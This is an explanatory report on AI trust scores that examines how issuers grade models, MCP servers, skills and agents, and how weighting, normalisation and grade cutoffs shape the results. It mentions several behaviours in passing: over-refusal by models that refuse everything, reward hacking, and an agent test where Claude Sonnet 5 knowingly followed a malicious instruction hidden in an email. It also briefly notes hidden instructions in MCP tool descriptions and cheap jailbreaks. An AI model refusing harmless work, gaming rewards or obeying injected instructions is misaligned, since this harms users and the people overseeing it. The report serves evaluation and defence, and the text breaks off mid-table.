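# Single-number trust scores for AI models, plugins, prompts and agents: what they hide and how users act on them

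## What is a trust score for an AI artifact, and who issues them?

A trust score is a single number or letter grade that sums up how safe or trustworthy a piece of AI technology is. Security firms, software registries, benchmark companies and industry associations publish such scores for AI models and for the tools, instructions and agents built around them.

Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to read the team's calendar and book meetings. The developer searches a public registry for a tool that connects the agent to the calendar, and finds one by an author nobody on the team has heard of. The listing shows a name, a one-line description and a grade of B. Chi, in *How the Archestra MCP server quality score works*, describes this kind of choice as "plugging code from a stranger into an agent loop", where the code can read files, call other services and write data. The developer could spend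 an afternoon reading the source code or rely on the grade.

### Models, prompts, agents, tools and skills

In this report, an AI artifact is anything someone can use in an AI system. A model is a trained program, such as Claude or Gemini, that takes in text and produces a reply. A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives to a model. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and usually some memory, so it can carry out a task with many steps, such as fixing a bug, without a person directing each step. A plugin is an add-on that gives a model or agent an ability it lacks.

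Many plugins are now MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a shared standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server can offer functions for the model to execute, data for it to read and ready-made prompts. The calendar tool would be a server with functions such as "list events" and "create event", each with a written description that the model would read when deciding what to do. An attacker can put malicious code in the server or hide instructions in the descriptions for the model to follow. PointGuard AI's *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers. Two-Thirds Aren’t Safe for Enterprise Use* describes the second attack as already in circulation.

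An agent skill is simpler. Agent Skills, the site that documents the format, defines a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions for a task. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference material. A skill might teach an agent how a company lays out its quarterly report. The security company Snyk points out that skills are natural-language instructions, not ordinary code, and that they shape what an agent does with the user's files. ClaudSkills, a site that lists and grades skills, says the agent carries out those instructions with the user's permissions. A graded skill is the nearest thing to a graded prompt, since most of what the grade covers is text for a model to read.

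### Scores in use by late 2026

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that writes security guidance, announced RiskRubric in August 2025. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) presented it as a one-page report card for models. Each model gets a grade from A to F, with a sub-grade for each of six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. These sub-grades are component scores, meaning scores on one dimension that go into the total. They draw on different kinds of evidence. For security, testers attack the model to see how it responds. For transparency, they check what the developer has published about training data and licence terms. At launch, RiskRubric covered more than 40 models, with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts for each.

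In June 2026, Catteddu (2026) extended the scheme to MCP servers and agents in *RiskRubric Updates*, reasoning that companies no longer deploy models alone, and set the launch of the new platform for the third quarter of the year. The update dropped the reputation pillar because it had mixed up a vendor's track record with a model's behaviour, and replaced it with "excessive agency", which concerns whether a system stays within its assigned scope. Security had counted for 25% of the score, reliability and privacy for 20% each, transparency and safety for 15% each, and reputation for 5%. Security now counts for 20% and each of the other five pillars for 16%. A model's grade could therefore change between versions of the scheme without any change in the model.

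The update also ended the reliance on a single testing engine. Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk became the first partners to run their own engines. As Catteddu describes it, a "confidence index" depends on how many distinct engines contributed to a score, so three engines that disagreed would apparently produce the same confidence as three that agreed.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models on benchmarks, issues the Artificial Analysis Safety Index for models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) launched the index on 1 December 2026. It combines five evaluations, some with harmful requests that a model should refuse and some with harmless ones that it should answer. The score is a mean of the two success rates, with more weight on refusal. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come top. The company deliberately left out bias,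 manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. "Safety" in this index therefore means how well a model handles a few harms that almost everyone condemns. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records would learn little from the score about whether the model might leak them.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, grades chat models with words such as "Poor". Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists several limitations: the prompts are artificial, each test is a single exchange, and the results carry substantial uncertainty.

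The security firm Adversa AI scores agents with its AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), and its *AIRQ* (2026) announced a ranking of more than 100 agents in June. The score combines how easily an attacker could compromise an agent, how much damage a compromised agent could do, and how strong its defences are. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* defines the score as the amount of "risk appetite" that an agent supports, so a high score does not simply mean low danger. A powerful agent gains points when its defences keep up with its power, and a well-defended agent that can do very little scores low. The evidence comes from vendors' documents, published vulnerabilities and independent research on each agent's default settings. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* says this is not a hands-on audit, but SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked* could easily have led readers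 to think it was.

MCP servers have attracted the most graders. PointGuard AI, another security firm, graded 36,527 servers with public code on GitHub and gave 67% of them a D or an F. Fewer than 15% earned an A or a B. Half of the grade depends on security, which covers known weaknesses found by scanning the code, passwords or keys left in the code, and whether the project maintains a security policy. Another 30% depends on upkeep and the publisher's standing, and the last 20% on downloads, likes, stars and forks. A new server by an unknown author may therefore have clean code and still lose many of the points in the other half. This means the grades do not quite support PointGuard AI's claim that 67% of the servers have serious security flaws. Some of the servers with a D or an F may be obscure rather than dangerous, and the distribution of grades alone cannot show how many.

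PointGuard AI also concludes that companies whose agents use public servers are overwhelmingly likely to be running code they would not knowingly allow. That does not follow from the survey either, because it counts every server once, no matter how many companies use it.

Other issuers grade MCP servers on different criteria. *What Is an MCP Server Trust Score?* (2026), from Dominion Observatory, a directory of more than 22,500 servers, defines trust as a number from 0 to 100 that measures uptime, response speed, the share of calls that succeed, and consistency over time. These four factors measure reliability, so a server that copied the user's files to a third party would lose no points on them if it responded promptly and without errors. Archestra's catalogue has a 0-to-100 "quality score", which Chi calls a filter for triage and not a safety stamp. Arcade's *How We Score Every MCP Server*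 sets out grades from A+ to F, with different weights for servers whose code is public and servers that run on someone else's machine.

| Issuer | Scale | Weight of the security component | Other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard AI | A to F | 50% | Upkeep and publisher 30%, popularity 20% |
| Arcade, public code | A+ to F | None | Tool definitions 50%, project support 30%, protocol 20% |
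| Arcade, hosted servers | A+ to F | 30% | Protocol 40%, project support 30% |
| Chi, for Archestra | 0 to 100 | None under that name | Protocol 40%, GitHub metrics 20%, documentation 20%, code quality 20% |
| Dominion Observatory | 0 to 100 | None | Performance in use 70%; metadata, documentation and GitHub activity 30% |

An A from Arcade for a server with public code and an A from PointGuard AI have little in common except the letter.

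Skill registries show scores when users are choosing a skill. Maple, in *The Tessl Registry now has security scores, powered by Snyk*, describes a listing where the security score appears beside separate information on quality and impact. ClaudSkills starts every skill at 100 points, subtracts points for each finding based on its severity, and converts the result to a letter grade. At skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel, users see audit results and risk levels from three security firms before installing a skill. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* puts the number of skills at over 60,000, and the registry hides those flagged as malicious from its search results.

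Some issuers do not combine their findings into a single score. The security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of model safety tests that reports each hazard separately. Each model's page gives one percentage for chemical misuse, another for biological misuse and another for "reward hacking", which means cheating to complete a task. The MCP registry Glama likewise sorts security findings into "malicious" and "risky" and scores the quality of tool definitions separately.

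The well-known *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, gives companies such as Anthropic, Meta and Mistral letter grades for their conduct across several domains. Despite its name, it falls outside this report's subject because it does not grade particular models.

Many of the issuers sell security products. PointGuard AI sells a gateway that controls which MCP servers a company's agents may reach, and Snyk and Adversa AI sell security services. Vendors have also been involved in RiskRubric from the start. Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025) names the Cloud Security Alliance, Haize Labs and Noma as Harmonic's partners on the first version. *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for the second version. The new rules require an operator to disclose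 when it scores its own or an affiliate's products.

### A rank, a quantity or a probability

A trust score such as 72 or B can represent a rank, an amount of something, or the probability of an event, and each supports different conclusions.

A ranking shows the order of models but not the size of the gaps between them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranked the safeguards of four leading models from least to most secure. It also measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each model to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

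Unlike dollars, points on a trust scale are not a unit. A model with 80 points is not twice as safe as one with 40, and the step from 60 to 70 need not reflect the same real difference as the step from 80 to 90. Letter grades are even coarser. On Arcade's scale, 79 is a B, while 80 and 89 are both As. Even a score calculated from percentages can lack a unit. The Artificial Analysis index takes a weighted mean of the refusal rate, which is a share of harmful requests, and the compliance rate, which is a share of harmless ones, so the result is not a share of anything.

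A probability is the chance of a stated event under stated conditions. Gray Swan's misuse figures, for example, give the "chance of a break within one attempt", where a break means that an attack got past the model's safeguards. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons is 1.4%. Unlike a letter grade such as B, a probability can be used to estimate the risk over many attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in a hundred would be 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%. This is only a rough guide, since real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn, and some requests may never succeed.

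### Calibration and appropriate reliance

Calibration is the match between a score and how often the predicted outcome occurs. Suppose an issuer gave each of 1,000 servers a 3% chance of leaking data within a year. If about 30 of them leaked data, the score would be well calibrated. If 150 did, it would be badly calibrated, even if servers given a 20% chance leaked more often still and the score therefore ranked the two groups correctly.

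PointGuard AI and Arcade issue letter grades but don't predict how many artifacts with each grade will go wrong. No one can judge whether the grades are well calibrated until someone specifies an outcome for each grade and counts how often it occurs.

Appropriate reliance means that users rely on an artifact where it is dependable and hold back where it is not. A team might sensibly connect one of those 3% servers to a public weather feed but refuse to connect it to payroll, because the stakes differ even though the score is the same. Good calibration therefore cannot guarantee appropriate reliance, since a user can see an accurate score and still give the server access to everything.

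### The case for one number

Developers don't have time to read all the evidence. AIRQ alone rates each agent on 21 factors, which makes at least 2,100 entries for its first hundred agents, and a developer who needs to connect a calendar has perhaps five minutes. Sima says the idea for RiskRubric came from security teams who described approvals piling up, engineers waiting and risk decisions turning into guesswork. Without a grade, developers often check nothing and, as Catteddu puts it, default to whatever tool is most popular or powerful. Even a crude grade can improve on that. The detail can also remain available, and the Cloud Security Alliance published a white paper on how the evidence is combined into the grade for those who want more than the letter.

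Models are hard to compare without a total score. If two models were scored on six unrelated pillars, with no ties, one would beat the other on all six in only one of every 32 pairs (2 × 1/2^6). Pillar scores probably rise and fall together to some extent, so the true figure is likely higher, but often one model will be better on privacy and the other on security. The buyer must then decide how to trade privacy against security. Without published weights, buyers still make that decision, but privately and perhaps differently each time. If an issuer publishes its weights, people can at least dispute them.

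A single figure is also easy to record. TechIntelPro's *Trust3 AI Launches Trustscore for AI Agent Risk Rating* (2026) describes a product that offers compliance and legal teams a "single, auditable number" to track and to defend before regulators. This is a vendor's pitch, but the need is real, since an organisation that approves an agent may later have to explain why.

Scores can also put pressure on developers who lag behind. Most people will not follow an argument about the design of safeguards, but anyone can see who came last. FAR.AI built its leaderboard around this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that at least some developers already run in production, so a developer at the bottom cannot easily claim that the standard is out of reach. FAR.AI was describing an aim at launch and had no results yet to show whether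 developers respond by improving their safeguards.

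## How are many measurements turned into one number?

An issuer builds a trust score by choosing the components, putting them on one scale, giving each a weight, combining them and usually dividing the result into grades. Statisticians have long argued over the same steps in indices that rank countries and universities. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) treats weights as value judgements whatever method produces them. The other steps are largely value judgements too, and several of them can change which model ranks first without any change in the models.

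### Choosing the components

Whatever an issuer leaves out gets a weight of zero, as data privacy does in the Artificial Analysis index.

An issuer that starts from a legal text has to translate it into tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) did this for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The code names four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The team linked public benchmarks to specific harms and those harms to the four dangers, and picked the 19 benchmarks that seemed to give the clearest evidence. They used these to build the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that covers 18 models. Emmerson and colleagues accept that other experts might reasonably have picked different benchmarks.

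Components can also overlap. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology that scores the full record of an agent's work on a task on ten components. Four of them cover tool use: whether the agent picked the right tools, gave them the right inputs, got correct outputs and reported those outputs faithfully. Together these four make up 43% of the weight in the "Composite Trust Score", while security makes up 8%.

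The OECD handbook warns of double counting, which happens when two components measure much the same thing and each receives a weight. Correlation alone cannot show whether this has happened. In the handbook's example, the shares of firms that use the internet and that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet someone building an index might reasonably want both. In AgentAudit, picking the right tool and reporting its output honestly seem to be separate abilities. It is less clear why a wrong output from a tool that an attacker has tampered with should count against the agent with a weight of 15%, nearly twice that of security.

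Some components do not apply to every test. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation for agents, scores a task on whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the threat and whether it finished the user's legitimate job. If a task includes no legitimate job, that component gets a weight of zero and the other two make up the whole score. This is fairer than recording a zero for a job that never existed, but it means that a score of 70 can be based on different components in different tasks.

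### Putting the components on one scale

Raw results may be percentages, counts of flaws, dollar costs or yes-or-no answers, so they need a common scale and direction before anyone can add them up. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of filters that screen out harmful requests, subtracts each of two error rates from 1 so that higher is better for both.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe min-max normalisation as the most common method:

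normalised score = (raw score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

One method rescales results so that the best performer gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The main alternative is standardisation, which subtracts the average from each result and divides by the standard deviation, so the score shows how far the result is above or below average. It may work badly when a few extreme results stretch the distribution.

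*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ranks models on their capabilities using min-max normalisation, with the lowest and highest scores taken from the models tested. A model's score therefore depends on which other models were tested.

Scores from HELM AIR show how much this can matter. This Stanford benchmark tests models against risks named in government regulations and company policies. The Future of Life Institute collected the results for eight models in November 2025. Newer models have since overtaken the leaders, but the figures still illustrate the arithmetic.

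| Risk category | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Qwen3 235B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lowest of eight | Highest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Content safety | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Societal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Legal and rights-related | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

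Suppose an issuer applied min-max normalisation to each category and then took the average. With all eight models in the group, GPT-5 would get 0.96 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.94. If the issuer had tested only GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3, the three models with the best averages, content safety scores would range only from 0.81 to 0.88. GPT-5's 0.83 would then be close to the bottom and become 0.29. Claude's overall score would be 0.89 and GPT-5's 0.78. Dropping the five weaker models therefore reverses the order of the top two, although their raw scores stay the same.

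An issuer can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for example at 0% and 100%. Scores then stay comparable from one year to the next. But components on a fixed scale can vary by very different amounts, which affects how much each one actually influences the final score.

### Weights and what they do

GPT-5 beats Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the plain average of the four categories, 0.93 to 0.90. But Claude is ahead on content safety by 0.05, and GPT-5 is ahead by 0.05 on the average of the other three categories. If content safety has weight w and the other three share the rest equally, the totals are:

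Claude 4.5 Sonnet = 0.88w + 0.91(1 − w)

GPT-5 = 0.83w + 0.96(1 − w)

The two tie at 0.895 when w, the weight on content safety, is 50%. Claude wins at any higher weight, for example by 0.892 to 0.882 at 60%. A company building a chatbot for children might well put that much weight on content safety, and a company automating its servers probably would not. Both could defend their choice, but they would get different winners.

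Many issuers avoid arguments over weights by giving every component the same weight. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control robots and other physical machines, calls equal weighting a "neutral default" but concedes that no data support it. The OECD handbook disagrees that it is neutral, because equal weights are still weights. How much each metric counts also depends on how the issuer groups the metrics. EmbodiedGovBench divides 18 metrics into four families, then weights the families equally and the metrics within each family equally. Since 18 is not divisible by four, the families differ in size, and a metric in a smaller family counts for more than one in a larger family.

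The published weights may also differ from each component's actual influence on the total. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three are uncorrelated but publication scores have seven times the variance of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the total, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1.6% for the last two, but their own definitions give 11%.) The dean could fix this by standardising the scores, but correlation could still make the components' influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, they each account for 66% of the variation in the total, and publications for 23%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. A researcher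 could fairly complain that publications have less influence than their one-third weight suggests.

In published indices too, a component's weight can differ from its influence on the score. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five components a weight of two sevenths each. Holding one of them fixed would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the index, but holding the other fixed would have removed less than a tenth, because some components tended to fall when others rose. In the 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of countries' progress, weights ranged from 11% to 33%, yet all four components had about the same influence because they rose and fell together. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

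HELM AIR shows a milder version of this. A component's effective weight is its share of the variation in the total, calculated as the covariance of the weighted component with the total, divided by the variance of the total. Each component has a nominal weight of 25%, but the effective weights across the eight models are about 32% for system and operational risks, 29% for societal risks, 22% for legal risks and 18% for content safety. Scores for system and operational risks vary far more between models than scores for content safety, so they affect the ranking more.

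Readers can't tell from a statement such as "security counts for half of the grade" how far security separates one product from another. If nearly every MCP server in a registry had the same security score, most of the differences in grade would come from popularity and upkeep. An issuer could easily publish each measurement's effective weight, meaning how much it contributes to differences in grade, next to its stated weight.

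### Combining the scores

Suppose an agent has ten equally weighted component scores. Nine are 95 and the tenth, security, is 20. The table shows the results of applying five common rules to this agent and to a second agent whose security score is 31. In the formulas, x₁ to xₙ are the component scores, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1.

| Rule | Formula | Security 20 | Security 31 | Compensatory? |
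|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ | 87.5 | 88.6 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ | 81.3 | 84.9 | Yes, less so |
| Harmonic mean | 1 / (w₁/x₁ + … + wₙ/xₙ) | 69.1 | 78.7 | Yes, less still |
| Minimum | smallest of x₁, …, xₙ | 20 | 31 | No |
| Floor rule | weighted mean, but at most 30 if security is 29.9 or less | 30 | 88.6 | Only above the floor |

Aggregation is compensatory when a good result on one component makes up for a bad result on another. In a weighted mean, the weights determine how large a gain on one component offsets a given loss on another, even if the issuer meant them to express importance. AgentAudit's default weights are 15% for tool correctness and 8% for security, so a gain of 8 points on tool correctness cancels a loss of 15 points on security.

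Under the geometric and harmonic means, offsetting a drop in a low score takes larger gains elsewhere than under the weighted mean. If the first agent raised its security score from 20 to 30, its total would rise by 1 point under the weighted mean, 3.4 points under the geometric mean and 9 points under the harmonic mean. A developer would therefore have more reason to fix the worst problem. The OECD handbook still correctly classes the geometric mean as compensatory, since the total would be 60 even if security fell to 1 out of 100. The harmonic mean would be 9, because it cannot exceed ten times the lowest of ten equally weighted scores.

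HiveTrace uses both the harmonic and the geometric mean. A filter can fail by letting harmful requests through or by blocking harmless ones. HiveTrace combines the two success rates with a harmonic mean, so a filter that blocks everything scores zero instead of the 50% it would get from a plain average. It then takes the harmonic mean of scores on related datasets and the geometric mean across groups of datasets. The table above shows that the harmonic mean penalises imbalance more strongly, but HiveTrace gives the opposite as its reason for using the geometric mean across groups. Under its rules, a filter can therefore make up for a bad group of datasets more easily than for a bad dataset within a group.

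Changing the formula doesn't always change the outcome. In 2010 the United Nations switched the Human Development Index from a weighted mean to a geometric mean so that countries could no longer fully offset poor health with high income. Paruolo and colleagues recalculated the 2010 index with the old formula and found that the three components would have been just as balanced. The choice of mean matters most when a product's component scores are uneven. If they are all the same, every rule in the table gives that same score.

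When the overall score is the minimum of the component scores, a high score on one component cannot make up for a low score on another. On HELM AIR, Qwen3 has a higher average than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.79 to 0.74) but a lower minimum (0.61 to 0.64). Gemini ranks higher on the minimum because of a 0.03 gap in one category, and Qwen3's leads of 0.05 to 0.12 in the other three have no effect. A minimum is also more sensitive to chance than an average, because one unluckily low measurement can set the whole score, and each added component makes this more likely.

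A floor rule keeps the average but caps the total when a critical score is too low. Nag and colleagues added one to AgentAudit because nine competent scores can hide a severe failure in the tenth. The total cannot exceed 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity (how closely the agent followed the expected steps) scores 29.9 or less. The cap penalizes poor security far more than the weights do. With AgentAudit's default weights, an agent with nine scores of 95 and a security score of 20 would get 89 without the cap, more than the 87.5 it would get with equal weights. The cap also makes the total jump at the threshold. With equal weights and the other nine scores still at 95, raising the security score from 29.9 to 30 raises the total from 30 to 88.5.

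The cap covers only three components, and instruction integrity, which measures whether an attacker managed to replace the user's request, is not among them. An agent that scored zero on instruction integrity and 95 on everything else would get 81 overall, though an attack that successful would probably lower its security score too.

Averaging can also undo a floor rule at a later stage. AgentAudit applies the cap to each task, then takes a plain mean across tasks. In a trial with nine tasks, GPT-5 hit the cap of 30 on two, one with a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules) and one with malicious instructions hidden in an email. It scored 90 or more on the other seven, and its overall score was 80.6, from which a reader could not tell that the cap had applied.

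AgentAudit also sorts each run into a behavioural class. On the trial's email task, it classed GPT-5 as safe through incompetence and gave it a score of 30, while it classed Claude Sonnet 5 as knowingly following the malicious instruction and gave it 91. A composite score that is so much higher for the second outcome is hard to read as a measure of trust. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own, and each model attempted each task only once.

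Emmerson and colleagues let users of the Systemic Risk Index switch between an average and a worst-case score. They rewrite each test question in several ways without changing the harm it asks for, and place it in simulated workplace scenarios. The average score counts every version. The worst-case score takes a model's lowest score on each question and averages those. It is 14 to 37 points lower than the average score across the 18 models. Because the worst-case score still averages across questions, a good answer to one question can make up for a terrible answer to another.

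The same dashboard has a slider for a model's capability. If s is the safety score, c is a capability score from Artificial Analysis and w is the slider's setting, the result is a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 when w is 0 and 57 when w is 0.5. If two models behave equally well, the more capable one gets the lower score, on the reasoning that it could do more damage. Adversa AI's ranking, by contrast, places a well-defended agent higher if it is more powerful.

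Agent skills often rely on other skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) scores a chain of skills by multiplying their trust scores, so five skills with a score of 0.9 each would come to 0.59. This makes sense if the scores are independent probabilities, since five skills that each had a 90% chance of being safe would all be safe 59% of the time. But Bhardwaj's scores draw on a skill's origin, behaviour, community and history, and nothing guarantees that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the skill is safe.

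### Cutting the score into grades

Letter grades add a jump at every boundary. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index shows this clearly because it includes both numbers and letters, although it rates companies rather than artifacts. Expert reviewers give each company a letter in six domains. The institute converts the letters into numbers, with 2.7 for a B-, 2.3 for a C+ and 2.0 for a C. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains.

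In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. In July 2026 its score fell by 0.03 points to 2.28 and it got a C, with an arrow marking the decline, although the report's text still has a C+ next to the 2.28. Over the same period, the panel went from eight reviewers to seven and the number of indicators rose from 35 to 37, so the change may have had little to do with OpenAI.

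The published grades fit a rule of always rounding down. The report stresses that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic, with 2.66, would have risen from a C+ to a B-, OpenAI would have kept its C+, and only Mistral would have failed.

The averages are also well above the grades for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic has a C+ overall and a D+ in that domain, OpenAI a C and a D+, Google DeepMind a C and a D, and Meta a D+ and an F. Each domain counts for one sixth of the average, so Anthropic could have scored zero on existential safety and still kept its C+. If the institute used each company's lowest grade instead of the average, no company would get more than a D+.

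The same letter grade can mean different things on different scales. The Systemic Risk Index has fifteen grades from F- to A+, and its published results fit equal bands of about 6.7 points. Anthropic gets a B+ for its overall score of 73.5 but a B for its cyber attacks score of 73.3. Google gets a C for 50.9, a score that would normally be a fail in an American school.

### Would another method give the same answer?

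An issuer can test how much a ranking depends on the scoring method by changing the method and recalculating. EmbodiedGovBench recommends ranking systems under at least three sets of weights and flagging any that change places. *SPQR* (2025), which compares methods for making image-generating models safer, tried nine variations in scaling, weights and other settings. It measured how well each new ranking matched the original with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation never fell below 0.964. The top three methods stayed the same throughout, and only the methods in tenth and eleventh place swapped. Weights therefore do not always matter, and a system that clearly wins on most components will stay first under almost any reasonable choice of weights.

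Changing the formula can change many grades even when the ranking stays fairly stable. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, scored 13 open-source agents with two formulas. The main one uses six inputs, including how freely the agent acts, how dangerous its tools are and how sensitive its data is. The second subtracts penalties and uses different weights. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but only six of the 13 agents (46%) got the same label from both formulas on a five-step scale from Low to Critical.

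The two results are compatible because if one formula gave every agent ten points more than the other, the order would be identical but many labels would change. The main formula also put 12 of the 13 agents in two of the five bands, so a shift of a few points could easily move an agent from one to the other. A company that bans every agent labelled "Elevated" would ban different agents depending on the formula. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first and advise against using it as a certificate.

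Separate issuers differ in more than their formulas. The best evidence on why ratings disagree comes from finance, where agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record (ESG) for investors. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each agency combined them, and split the disagreement into three sources:

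- Scope, where one agency covers something that another ignores, such as lobbying, accounted for 38%.
- Measurement, where agencies assess the same thing with different indicators, such as staff turnover or lawsuits for labour practices, accounted for 56%.
- Weight accounted for 6%.

Weights are the easiest part of a score to see and argue about, but agreeing on them would have done very little to reconcile the ESG agencies' ratings, which had already diverged before any weights were applied. Weights decided the winner in the HELM AIR example because both models took the same tests and had nearly equal averages.

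Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that rated a company well in one category tended to rate it well in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Component scores from one issuer may therefore be less independent than they look, especially if a single AI judge produces all of them, as in AgentAudit.

These percentages may not carry over to AI. Scope probably matters more among the graders of MCP servers, since some give security half the weight and others leave it out. But measurement can also cause large differences. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that the model Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on a multiple-choice test when a program searched its written reply for the answer, and 86.6% when the program compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option. Two issuers could therefore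 publish scores 41 points apart for the same model, even if they used the same benchmark and weights.

Credit ratings show that close agreement is possible. Berg and colleagues report a 99% correlation between credit rating agencies. They attribute the lower agreement among ESG ratings partly to the lack of the shared accounting standards that credit ratings have had for a century, and partly to the lack of a target as clear as whether a borrower defaults. Issuers of AI trust scores so far have neither shared standards nor a clear target.

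## What does one number hide about a model or an agent?

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index combines five evaluations of a model into one number. Four adapt the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether a model still refuses harmful requests when the user tries common tricks to get around refusals. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) includes 500 adversarial prompts that experts wrote about threats to national security and public safety, each with its own marking rubric.

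If the index's "refusal-weighted mean" is an ordinary weighted mean, then

score = wR + (1 − w)C

where R is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, C is the share of harmless requests that it answers, and w, the weight on refusal, is more than one half. Counting harmless requests only partly solves the problem of models that refuse too much. A model that refuses everything has an R of 100 and a C of 0, so it scores 100w, which is above 50. A model that answers everything scores below 50. A harmonic mean, which HiveTrace uses for its filters, would give both of them zero.

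Useful models can also get the same score with opposite strengths. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for one third. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones then scores 80, as does a model that refuses 75% and answers 90%. The second model lets through two and a half times as many harmful requests, while the first turns away four times as many harmless ones. A school would probably prefer the first model, and a poisons helpline the second. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate separately, so readers who check that chart can tell the two models apart.

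The index does not cover most kinds of harm. Artificial Analysis published a taxonomy alongside it with 15 examples of risks, of which the index covers four: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Later versions may add leaks of personal data, malicious tool calls, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and "dark patterns" (steering users against their own interests). The narrow list avoids disputes over questions such as how much flattery is too much, but it leaves buyers with no information about flattery, which ordinary customers will encounter far more often than requests for nerve agents.

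### Models with and without their filters

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A closed model is available only through a service that its developer controls, and the developer can add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's service but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate a motivated attacker, who would be unlikely to install them.

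The index compares one product's model and filters with another product's bare model. This comparison makes sense for judging what an attacker could get out of each model, but it is less helpful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind a good filter.

Filtering a model's replies can change its grade. In MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, two models from the French company Mistral each got "Fair" alone and "Good" with a filter on their replies. MLCommons advises readers of its French-language results to go by the grade for the configuration they use, and that advice still applies even though these models are now old.

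A refusal score also leaves out how much a model could help with dangerous tasks if its safeguards failed. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report a model's dangerous capabilities before safety measures are applied as well as its behaviour afterwards. They tested four models, all since replaced by newer ones. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, so their refusal scores would have been close. But o1 correctly answered 70–75% of questions about hazardous chemistry, compared with 45% for Gemini, so someone who got past the safeguards would have gained more from o1.

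### Hazards that diverge

Gray Swan's separate results for three models from November 2026 are as follows, where lower is better:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
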